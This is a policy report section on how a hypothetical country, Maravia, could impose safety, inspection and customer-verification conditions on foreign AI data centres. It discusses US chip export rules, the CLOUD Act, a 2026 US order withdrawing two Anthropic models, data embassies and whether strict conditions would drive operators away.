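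In October 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, created a scheme for approving foreign data centres in advance. An approved site could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The terms, published in the Federal Register (2024), overlap with most of what a host country might want.

| Subject | What the 2024 scheme asks for | Possible clash with the host |
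|---|---|---|
| Customers | A list of current and potential customers with the application, then a report every six months on current customers and their use of the site | The host's privacy or confidentiality law |
| Incidents | A plan for identifying, investigating and reporting them | Different definitions and deadlines |
| Inspection | On-site reviews by US officials | Foreign officials need the host's consent to investigate on its soil |
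| Security | Physical security, staff vetting, a cybersecurity plan and no Chinese equipment | The host may use or favour Chinese suppliers |
| Shutdown | No such duty, but BIS can suspend or revoke the approval | Losing the approval stops new chips and leaves the old ones running |

An applicant may leave out its customer list if there is "a legal prohibition" on sharing it. The requirement for six-monthly reports does not expressly include this exception, so a company whose host country forbids disclosure could get approval and then struggle to keep it.

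BIS also considers whether the host government has given assurances that the technology will be safe and secure. This gives Maravia some bargaining power, because it could offer those assurances in return for copies of the site's reports and a place on each inspection.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three tiers. According to Tom's Hardware, the United States and 18 close allies faced few restrictions, and countries in the bottom tier could buy nothing. A country in the middle tier could generally import the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips, or 100,000 if its government reached an agreement with Washington. Companies that met strict security requirements could get up to 320,000. By BIS's measure of performance, the port's 40,000 B200s equal about 91,000 H100s, so if Maravia had been in the middle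 tier, it would have needed either an agreement or an operator with special approval.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but left it in the regulations for another 18 months. It also drafted a rule that would have required American permission for "virtually all exports" of AI chips (Bloomberg Government, *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales*, 2026). The Commerce Department withdrew that draft in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026). A host planning a data centre in this period could not have known which American terms would apply when the centre opened.

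#### Terms for each deal

In the meantime, the US government set conditions case by case. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) describes a May 2025 agreement with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) that included a five-gigawatt campus and the import of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The two governments had not yet settled the security terms. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or the equivalent, to each of two companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

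The department did not spell out those requirements, and the Middle East Institute (2026) recommended publishing them. Publication would help host regulators as well as companies, because regulators need to see the terms to avoid contradicting them. One known condition, in the chip licence for a site Microsoft runs in the Emirates, restricts access by personnel from embargoed countries or blacklisted organisations, according to War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025). If Maravia had a similar site and one of its inspectors was also a citizen of an embargoed country, the operator might have to choose between admitting her and keeping its licence.

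The United States also uses chip licences to require customer verification. In January 2026 BIS began considering some chip sales to China case by case. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export (Covington, 2026). According to Morgan Lewis, exporters must also require buyers to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips. This duty is similar to one that the United States proposed for cloud companies in 2024 but has not finalised.

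### The rule in force since November 2026

The current rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Under its main provision, on remote use, a company needs an American licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the site will supply significant compute to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. "Knowing" includes awareness of a high probability, so a provider cannot protect itself by not asking who will use the site.

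BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of *total processing performance*, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A B200 performs 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 2,250 × 16 = 36,000 units. The threshold is therefore about 333 B200s, fewer than 1% of the chips at the port. At a realistic speed, those 333 chips would take more than ten years to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations. A host that checked only customers above California's threshold would miss nearly every customer of concern to the US government.

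The duty can also arise long after the chips arrive. If a Chinese company bought Corvane while Corvane was renting 10,000 chips at the port, the British provider would need an American licence to continue the service, even though no chips had moved and Maravian law had not changed. Sites that already had such customers when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about these older arrangements are open to challenge. The restriction does not apply to systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media.

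The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS thinks chips are more likely to be diverted from there. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. An American cloud provider in Malaysia can therefore get chips more easily than a Malaysian one. This could lead these five countries to rely more on American operators, for whose sites the United States is both home state and supplier state.

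The US government is also putting pressure on host governments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under American export controls. A host that declines to enforce those controls, as Malaysia did, now risks its supply of chips.

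Maravia can cooperate with the United States without adopting American foreign policy. Maravia's verification rule could start at 300 chips and require providers to record the country of every large customer's ultimate parent company. It needs that information anyway to find split orders. The provider and the US government would still settle whether a Chinese-owned customer may rent the chips, unless Maravia had its own reason to object.

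### The CLOUD Act

American authorities can also demand data stored at a foreign site without going there. In 2013 prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft argued that the warrant had no force abroad, and an appeals court agreed. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, before the Supreme Court could decide the case.

The act applies to companies that provide communications or cloud services and are subject to American jurisdiction. They must hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control" wherever they store it. Investigators still need the usual legal authority. For the contents of a customer's files, this is normally a warrant from a judge who has found probable cause of a crime. A foreign company that does enough business in the United States can also be subject to the act, so the British provider could be ordered to hand over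 data. The act would probably cover files that a customer has uploaded, including model weights.

A provider can object under the act if local law forbids the disclosure, but the test is narrow. The provider has 14 days to ask the court to cancel or change an order for the contents of communications. It must reasonably believe that the customer is neither American nor living in the United States, and that obeying would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". A government qualifies if it has a special data agreement with Washington, as Britain and Australia do. The judge can cancel or change the order only if the disclosure would actually break that law and the interests of justice, including both countries' interests, favour the provider.

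Maravia has no such agreement. If its law protected a hospital's files at the port, the provider could only ask the judge to weigh the two countries' interests under older case law. The Supreme Court held in 1987 that a foreign law forbidding disclosure does not stop an American court from ordering it. Investigators can also get a court order forbidding the provider to tell anyone about the demand, so Maravia might never learn of it.

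In June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, a senior lawyer at Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French approval. He said he could not, but added that it had never happened.

Encryption protects data better than a legal objection does. The act does not require providers to be able to decrypt data, so a provider without the tenant's keys cannot hand over anything readable. Maravia's inspectors could not read the data either, so a host that promotes confidential computing to keep data from the US government should decide beforehand how it will get the tenant's cooperation.

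### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic staff (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic then shut off both models for all customers to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

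The government did not publish the order or its reasons. Anthropic said officials were worried about ways to get around the models' safeguards, and it called the weaknesses minor and common to other models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the likely legal basis as a power to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department has often used this power for chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but never so broadly.

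The restrictions lasted 18 days. In a letter of 30 June, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required". The models returned on 1 July.

The episode showed that control over a building may give a host little control over the model running in it. If Fable 5 had been running at the port, the chips, the electricity and the technicians would have stayed in place, but Maravia could have done nothing to bring the model back. A condition requiring the developer to maintain its service would have been useless, because Anthropic would not have defied its home government to satisfy a small foreign regulator. Hogg (2026), in *Anthropic's AI shutdown and the risk to Canada's data centres*, described the US government's power to shut off a model as an investment risk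 for Canadian provinces that are betting on data centres. If a developer rented 10,000 chips at $3 per chip-hour and stopped paying while its model was unavailable, the provider would lose about $13 million in 18 days.

Maravia can still prepare for the next withdrawal by requiring hospitals and banks that depend on a foreign model to keep a second one ready and practise switching to it. The second model should preferably come from a different country or have weights they can run themselves. Maravia can also require providers to tell the regulator immediately when a foreign order interrupts an essential service, unless the order forbids disclosure.

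The same 18 days also complicate the British government's argument that a country "cannot simply turn AI off". Washington was able to turn off two models worldwide because it could give orders to the company that controlled them, a power that a host country without a leading developer lacks.

### Hosts that give up authority

Some hosts compete for foreign data by promising not to interfere with it. A *data embassy* is a data centre, or part of one, that the host agrees to treat as subject to another state's law. Estonia arranged the first in 2017, ten years after cyberattacks showed how much it depended on its digital public services. It keeps copies of its land, population and business registers in a Luxembourg data centre, which Luxembourg's officials may not enter without permission. Monaco made a similar agreement in 2021.

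Those sites protect small countries' records. Gulf states want to apply the idea to commercial computing on a much larger scale. Since 2018 Bahraini law has allowed foreign states to apply their own law to approved cloud services in Bahrain. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law with three kinds of site, which ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* (2026) describes:

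| Type | Who uses it | Whose law applies |
|---|---|---|
| Private hub | A foreign government | That government's |
| Extended hub | An operator, for itself or its users | The guest country's |
| Virtual hub | Customers of a service provider | A foreign state that the customer's arrangement designates |

The consultation closed in May 2025, but Saudi Arabia does not appear to have enacted the law by early December 2026. Supporters thought it would cut compliance costs and reassure companies wary of storing data under an authoritarian government. Stephen Beard, a property adviser at Knight Frank, called the law "optically a fantastic move" but asked who decides the law in Saudi Arabia, according to Computer Weekly's *Data embassies and US embargo halt give Saudi AI hope*. His doubt is reasonable, because a government that can give up authority by decree may be able to take it back the same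 way, whereas a treaty would be harder to undo.

In May 2026 the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Bain published a voluntary framework for such agreements. It covers political commitment, the legal basis, data management, technical safeguards and operating rules. The two governments would log every request for access to data, and an independent body such as a joint commission could review the log. The framework also recommends independent audits, incident plans and AI safety evaluations that are stricter for more sensitive work.

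#### Which safety conditions survive?

Suppose Japan asked Maravia to treat the Japanese tenant's hall as a data embassy. If the agreement simply made the hall inviolable, Maravia would lose most of its conditions there. But Maravia could keep a version of each condition by writing it into the agreement.

| Condition | In a fully inviolable hall | What the agreement could preserve |
|---|---|---|
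| Customer verification | Maravia has no right to the records | Japan checks the customers and certifies that it has done so |
| Incident reporting | Maravia sees only what happens outside the hall | Japan reports any incident that affects other halls or outside systems |
| Inspection | Inspectors stop at the door | A joint team enters, and Maravia reads the power meter outside |
| Security standard | Maravia cannot check it | Both governments accept the same auditor's findings |
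| Shutdown | Maravia can cut power and cables from outside, though this may breach the agreement | Japan must stop a dangerous system within an hour, after which Maravia may act |

The shutdown clause needs the most care. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which inspired the Estonian agreement, does not let the host enter an embassy without consent, even in an emergency. The convention on consulates lets the host assume it has consent if there is a fire or another disaster that needs prompt action. Maravia should copy the consular rule and state that "disaster" includes an AI system causing serious harm.

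American chip conditions would still apply in the hall, because Japan and Maravia cannot waive them between themselves. If Maravia gave up its own conditions, the US government might still receive a customer list every six months while Maravia, which supplies the land and electricity, received nothing. The framework's joint commission would be more useful to Maravia if it could investigate safety incidents as well as requests for data.

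### A demand for one customer's records

Maravia's regulator suspects Corvane of building a cyberattack tool. It orders the British provider to produce its whole file on Corvane within 24 hours. The file is in London, and the provider replies that British law and its American chip licence prevent it from complying. We assume here that the licence forbids showing certain reports to anyone without BIS's permission.

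The regulator should ask which law blocks which document, because a single objection rarely covers the whole file.

| Record | Obstacle | What the provider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Corvane's name, parent company and chip-hours | Usually only a confidentiality clause in the contract | Hand them over within 24 hours, if the contract allows for legal orders |
| Passport copies and home addresses of Corvane's owners | British data protection law restricts sending personal data abroad | Give the names needed for the investigation, using an approved safeguard or a public interest exception |
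| The provider's latest report to BIS | The assumed licence term | Ask BIS for permission, and meanwhile supply the same facts from its own records |

The regulator gets the most useful information on the first day. It may wait a week for the personal details, and it may never see the American report. But it doesn't need the report if it can get the underlying customer records, unless the licence restricts those as well.

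If the two governments' demands conflict, the provider has to choose which to obey. Suppose Maravia's maximum fine is 10% of the site's annual revenue, or $105 million. If the provider breaks its chip licence and loses its next 10,000 chips, it loses about $263 million a year in rent, so it will probably pay the fine. Maravia could threaten to revoke the operating licence, but that would also cut off the hospitals that use the site.

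Maravia could reduce the problem by requiring companies applying for a licence to declare any foreign law or export condition that might stop them from meeting its rules. An order could then require the company to hand over everything it lawfully can, apply for foreign permission within two days and show the regulator the application. A company that did this in good faith would face no fine unless it had moved its records abroad to avoid Maravian inspectors. These requirements matter even more with a Chinese operator, because China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement agencies without official approval.

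Contracts can help too. Morgan Lewis notes that a Chinese customer may be unable to acknowledge in a contract that American export law applies to it. The firm suggests that both sides promise to give each other the accurate information they need to comply with whatever laws may apply, without endorsing any country's rules. The port's contracts could use the same wording for Maravian law.

### Agreements, joint visits and shared audits

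An agreement between governments is the surest remedy because only a government can change the foreign rule. Maravia could ask the United States to add a sentence to every chip licence for the port allowing the operator to show Maravia's regulator whatever it sends to BIS. The United States would give up little by agreeing if Maravia protected the information. A data agreement under the CLOUD Act would be harder to get. The United States requires the other country to have strong protections for privacy and civil liberties, and its agreement with Britain took effect three years after it was signed.

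Maravia can offer something in return because American officials need its consent to inspect the port, but this advantage is limited. Under a policy BIS adopted in 2022, if a host government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on a list that makes exports to it harder, and later move it to the Entity List. A refusal would therefore harm the operator first and Maravia's supply of chips soon afterwards.

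Joint inspections would suit both sides better. Nuclear inspectors have worked this way in the European Union since the 1990s, when the International Atomic Energy Agency and the EU's own inspectorate agreed to share tasks and equipment but draw their own conclusions. At the port, a Maravian inspector and an American one could draw one random sample of serial numbers and count the chips together. In separate interviews, the American could then ask about Chinese customers and the Maravian about cyberattack tools. Neither would have to accept the other's judgement, and the operator would have to open its halls only once.

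The two governments could also accept each other's audits and skip some visits. American and European medicines regulators do this for drug factories, after years of assessing each other's inspectors. Maravia has no inspection record for Washington to assess, so it would probably have to start by accepting American findings on locks, staff access and chip inventories. It would then ask for recognition of its own work after a few years of joint visits. It should keep its own checks on shutdown equipment, which the 2024 American scheme did not require.

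## Would strict conditions drive operators away?

Strict conditions could drive some operators away, but most conditions a host might want are a small burden compared with the electricity, land and time an AI data centre needs. The main exceptions are the highest security levels and any rule that makes large tenants leave. An operator's threat to go elsewhere is most credible before it builds, and becomes credible again when its chips need replacing.

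### Vernon's obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the Harvard economist Raymond Vernon described how bargaining power shifts from a foreign investor to its host, drawing mainly on mines and oil fields. Before a company digs, nobody knows whether the mine will be profitable, and the government lacks the money and skills to find out. It therefore offers low taxes and few obligations. Once the mine makes a profit, the risk has gone and the company can't move the shafts and railway. Local staff have also learned much of the business. The government now considers the old terms too generous and demands better ones. Vernon called the original deal an *obsolescing bargain*.

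The theory works less well for industries whose technology keeps changing. In 1987, Stephen Kobrin tested it on foreign manufacturers in developing countries and found that their bargains did not weaken over time as mining deals did. A host that needs a company's future technology still has a reason to keep the company happy.

An AI data centre's building and grid connection stay where they are, but the chips inside soon become outdated.

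### What can leave the port

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. That is about 64% of the total if the centre costs $55 billion, the midpoint of his range.

Suppose the British provider at Maravia's port bought 40,000 chips at $50,000 each, including servers and networking, for a total of $2 billion. If Huang's proportions hold, the rest of the site cost about $1.1 billion, mostly for the building, power equipment and cooling. In 2025 Amazon shortened the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. The table spreads the cost of the chips evenly over five years and everything else over 20.

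| Time since opening | Remaining value of chips, servers and network | Remaining value of building, power and cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Opening day | $2.0 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 1 year | $1.6 billion | $1.05 billion |
| 3 years | $0.8 billion | $0.94 billion |
| 5 years | About zero | $0.83 billion |

At first, most of the value is in equipment that the provider could ship abroad. A server with eight chips weighs about 140 kilograms, so the port's 5,000 servers weigh about 700 tonnes, which a large cargo aircraft could carry in seven trips.

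Leaving early would still be expensive. If the move took six months, the provider would lose about $525 million in income, and it would probably owe the Singaporean company rent on the halls until its lease ended. It would also have to find enough power elsewhere and might need American permission to send the chips there. Maravia could require its own export permit, as Malaysia does for advanced American AI chips, but refusing a permit just to keep the chips in the country could amount to expropriation.

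After about five years, the provider has to spend another $2 billion on new chips or let the site become outdated. It can put the new chips in any country that has space and power for them, so Maravia has to bargain again. This would probably happen gradually, because companies replace chips in batches and leases can last longer than the chips.

Vernon's theory fits the Singaporean company much better than the British provider, because the company can't move its building. Maravia needs the provider to verify customers and to suspend a single tenant, so it should settle the provider's duties before granting a licence and not count on tightening them later.

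### What do safety conditions cost?

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what the whole set of conditions would cost at an AI data centre. For part of the set, the European Commission's 2020 impact assessment for the NIS2 directive estimated that companies new to the rules would have to raise their spending on computer security by up to 22% in the first few years. If the companies at the port spent $45 million a year on security, a 22% increase would be about $10 million a year. The other figures in this table are assumptions.

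| Condition | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Customer verification | $5 million |
| Shutdown equipment ($10 million over ten years) and exercises | $2 million |
| Incident reports, inspections and audits | $3 million |
| Extra security measures | $10 million |
| Total | $20 million |

This is about 2% of the $1.05 billion the provider earns from the port each year. A one-week delay in opening would cost about the same in lost income. A price rise of 2.3 cents per kilowatt-hour would also cost about as much if the site used its full 100 megawatts all year. An operator choosing between Maravia and a neighbour should therefore care more about the electricity price and the date of the grid connection than about the safety rules.

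Some conditions could cost much more. If a tenant with 2,000 chips left because it didn't want inspectors near its code, the provider would lose $53 million a year until it found a replacement. The highest security level, SL5, would also cost far more than the amount in the table.

To leave, an operator also needs somewhere else to go. VPN companies could leave India over its record-keeping rules because they needed only a few rented servers. *The Geography and Geopolitics of Hyperscale* (Heyes, 2026) explains that a large data centre needs reliable energy, cooling, fast network connections and a big site with a low risk of natural disasters. These requirements rule out many countries, whatever their regulations. The public affairs firm APCO similarly warns in *Energy Policy in Asia Pacific Markets Is Reshaping AI Data Centre Investment* (2026) that companies may bypass places short of power,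 however attractive their tax terms.

Heyes thinks data localisation laws may deter investment altogether in smaller markets, which may have too few customers to pay for a local data centre. Rules on customer verification and incident reporting don't create that problem.

### Singapore's competitiveness debate

When Singapore's Parliament debated the Digital Infrastructure Bill on 6 and 7 October 2026, MPs including Sharael Taha and Saktiandi Supaat asked whether the new licensing rules could weaken the country's competitiveness and send investment to regional rivals, Lee reported. All the MPs nevertheless supported the bill.

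Tan Kiat How, the senior minister of state, replied that a clear legal framework would give businesses certainty, while the government could adjust the detailed requirements as circumstances changed. He also pointed out that other hosts were tightening their rules. Thailand had frozen approvals, and Spain and Australia were working on legislation.

His second argument is stronger than his first. A company deciding where to spend billions does value a stable framework, but Singapore has left most of the security requirements to later codes. However, an operator gains less by moving to a rival host if rival hosts are also adding rules.

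The 25 respondents to the government's July consultation broadly supported the bill's aims, according to MDDI's summary. They asked Singapore to accept existing international certificates, set clear thresholds for reporting incidents and allow enough time to adapt. Some thought six months was too short to work out whether they needed a licence, apply for one and change their contracts. The summary mentions no threats to leave, although the ministry would have little reason to publicise them.

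Singapore can demand more of operators than most hosts can, because it already has over 1.6 gigawatts of data centre capacity and companies compete to add more. They competed even in the latest application round, which required applicants to get at least half their power from green sources, according to EconoTimes' *AFP Reports Thailand Asked Developers to Pause 49 Data Center Projects*.

Singapore's pause on new data centres from 2019 to 2022 is weak evidence of how operators would respond to safety conditions. Many developers turned to Johor, just across the border in Malaysia, which became one of the region's largest data centre markets, but they went there because Singapore had no new capacity to offer.

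### Thailand's freeze

Thailand paused 166 data centre projects in September 2026, of which 49 were under construction and 117 were waiting for permits, according to PostToday's *เบรก 166 ดาต้าเซ็นเตอร์ รัฐรื้อกติกาใหม่สู่ Green Hub เอเชีย* (2026). The government gave four panels one month to draft standards on water, power, sites and the environment, according to The Nation Thailand's *Thailand pauses 166 data centre projects to rewrite rules* (2026).

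Stan (2026) reports in *Thailand halts 49 data centres, more than it has running* that the pause followed a complaint in Bangkok, which revealed that developers could get permits for data centres as warehouses. Such a permit system gives officials no obvious place to add conditions on computing.

For the 49 sites already under construction, the "freeze" was only a request. Danucha Pichayanan, who heads Thailand's state planning agency, told AFP that officials had asked the developers to cooperate but had no power to order a halt, EconoTimes reported. The government could withhold approval from the other 117 sites.

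Vernon's theory implies that the host's position should improve once construction starts, because a developer with a half-finished building can't easily leave. But the host can use this advantage only if it has a legal power that still applies at that stage. An operating licence provides that power, while a planning permit may not.

The requirements that followed in October mostly concern land, fuel and water, so they don't show how operators respond to safety conditions. A further draft, which the country's Data Centre Board was due to consider on 27 November, doesn't show this either, because it would make sites reuse at least 80% of the wastewater from their cooling towers each month.

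It is also too early to say how many of the paused developers will leave. Thailand's investment board has approved three projects worth 913 billion baht (about $27 billion), including 842 billion baht from TikTok, but some approvals may predate the pause. Malaysia is an obvious alternative, with 1,039 megawatts under construction in the first half of 2026, compared with 859 in Thailand.

Other places in the region are becoming stricter too. In Indonesia, the governor of West Java stopped one data centre over missing permits and an unfinished environmental assessment, according to *Thailand freezes 49 datacentre builds and 117 approvals*, BriefTea's summary of a Guardian report.

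### Places that advertise light regulation

Some governments compete for data centres by asking less of operators. APCO describes Asia-Pacific as splitting into markets that require operators to take a local partner and hubs that attract investment by not requiring one. Saudi Arabia has gone further with its draft law on data embassies.

Argentina's government has promoted the country to AI companies as a place with little regulation. It also offers large investors 30 years of stable tax and customs rules. In October 2025 OpenAI and the energy company Sur Energy signed a letter of intent for a data centre project there worth up to $25 billion. A letter of intent does not commit anyone to build, and Argentina also has plenty of land and wind power, so the project is weak evidence that light regulation attracts investment.

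The Gulf states also offer permissive rules on where to build, cheap energy and large investment funds, as the American think tank Brookings notes in *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). But a permissive host can still be dangerous. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centre facilities in the Middle East. A cautious operator might well accept customer checks in a safer country.

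### Why the home state may object

Even if an operator accepts Maravia's conditions, its home government may not want the most valuable work done there. Brookings warns that if much of the American AI industry depends on foreign sites, their hosts could gain leverage over US decisions and use it in a diplomatic dispute or crisis. That leverage would be hard to remove because relocating is costly. The sunk costs that strengthen a host in Vernon's theory therefore look like a security risk to the US government.

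Brookings also warns that hosts can use their own laws to make companies disclose data or change how they operate. Maravia's inspection and shutdown powers would let it do both. The country's security standard should be more welcome, because Brookings lists theft of model weights and sabotage among the main dangers. If Maravia wants to host American developers, it could therefore present the security standard first and offer firm limits on inspections and shutdowns.

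The analysis sets out questions for a nine-month series of papers and does not yet estimate how likely these dangers are. Google, which builds data centres abroad, funds the project through its charitable arm. Brookings wants the United States to decide which kinds of work can go to which countries and on what conditions, but it does not oppose foreign sites in general.

Training is the easiest work to keep at home, because it doesn't need to be near users. Answering questions, or *inference*, benefits more from being near users, but distance matters less for AI than for video calls, because a server 3,000 kilometres away adds about 30 milliseconds to an answer that may take several seconds. An operator that disliked Maravia's rules could serve Maravian customers from a neighbouring country without most of them noticing.

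### Could hosts agree on a minimum?

If Maravia and its neighbours all required the same things, an operator would gain nothing by moving between them. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* calls for agreements among like-minded states and common standards for AI facilities, though mainly to protect countries from losing access to foreign AI. The article compares such agreements to the International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries created after the 1973 oil crisis to share emergency reserves. It also argues that common rules would attract private investment, because companies would know what each government expected.

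Shipping is an example of how host countries can enforce a common standard. Since 1982 European maritime authorities have inspected foreign ships under a shared agreement and exchanged the results. A ship that inspectors repeatedly detain can lose access to every port in the region, so its owner can't avoid the standard by sailing to the next country. But a ship has to enter a European port to deliver cargo there, whereas a cloud provider can serve much of a region from outside it.

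The global minimum tax is a less encouraging precedent. In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15% tax wherever they operate. If one country charged less, others could collect the difference, which removed most of the reward for undercutting. In January 2026, after pressure from the US government, the participating countries exempted groups with American parent companies from these additional charges. A data centre agreement with the same exemption would not cover most large foreign data centres.

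#### The European Union

The EU's NIS2 directive already sets a common minimum for cybersecurity, and member states may set stricter rules. The European Commission and the EU courts can act against a government that fails to comply, but 23 of the 27 members had not written the directive fully into national law when the deadline passed in October 2024. The directive also contains no general duty to verify large compute customers or prepare to shut down when ordered, so the EU would need new legislation to add those requirements to the minimum.

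#### South-East Asia

The new American licence requirement for advanced chips covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The four governments could make a better case for removing it if they used the same customer checks and exchanged the names of large tenants.

However, nobody appears to have formally proposed common safety conditions for the region's data centres. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations decides by consensus, and its 2024 guide to AI governance is voluntary. Its members also compete for the same projects, as Johor's growth showed. The United States could end a joint effort by offering one member easier access to chips.

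#### Joint demands by middle powers

Middle powers are influential countries that are less powerful than the United States or China. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged them to work together in a speech at Davos in January 2026. He said Canada was cooperating with like-minded democracies on AI so that they would not have to choose between dominant states and giant cloud companies.

A group of hosts could, for example, ask Washington for copies of the reports that operators send to American export officials, or for notice before it withdraws a model that hospitals use. The United States might listen, because local opposition and slow grid connections make it harder to build data centres at home. But it still has more than half of the world's large cloud capacity, so it can wait longer than most hosts. The group's members would also want different things. A country with many data centres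 might care most about access for its inspectors, while one with few might only want a guaranteed supply of AI services.

Hosts most need a common minimum for expensive conditions, such as high security levels, where a neighbour could win a whole site by undercutting them. It matters less for cheap conditions, since an operator would hardly move to save 2% of its revenue. The expensive conditions are also the hardest to agree on, so Maravia and its neighbours could start with a common incident form and a shared panel of auditors, which would save operators money and give officials practice in working together.
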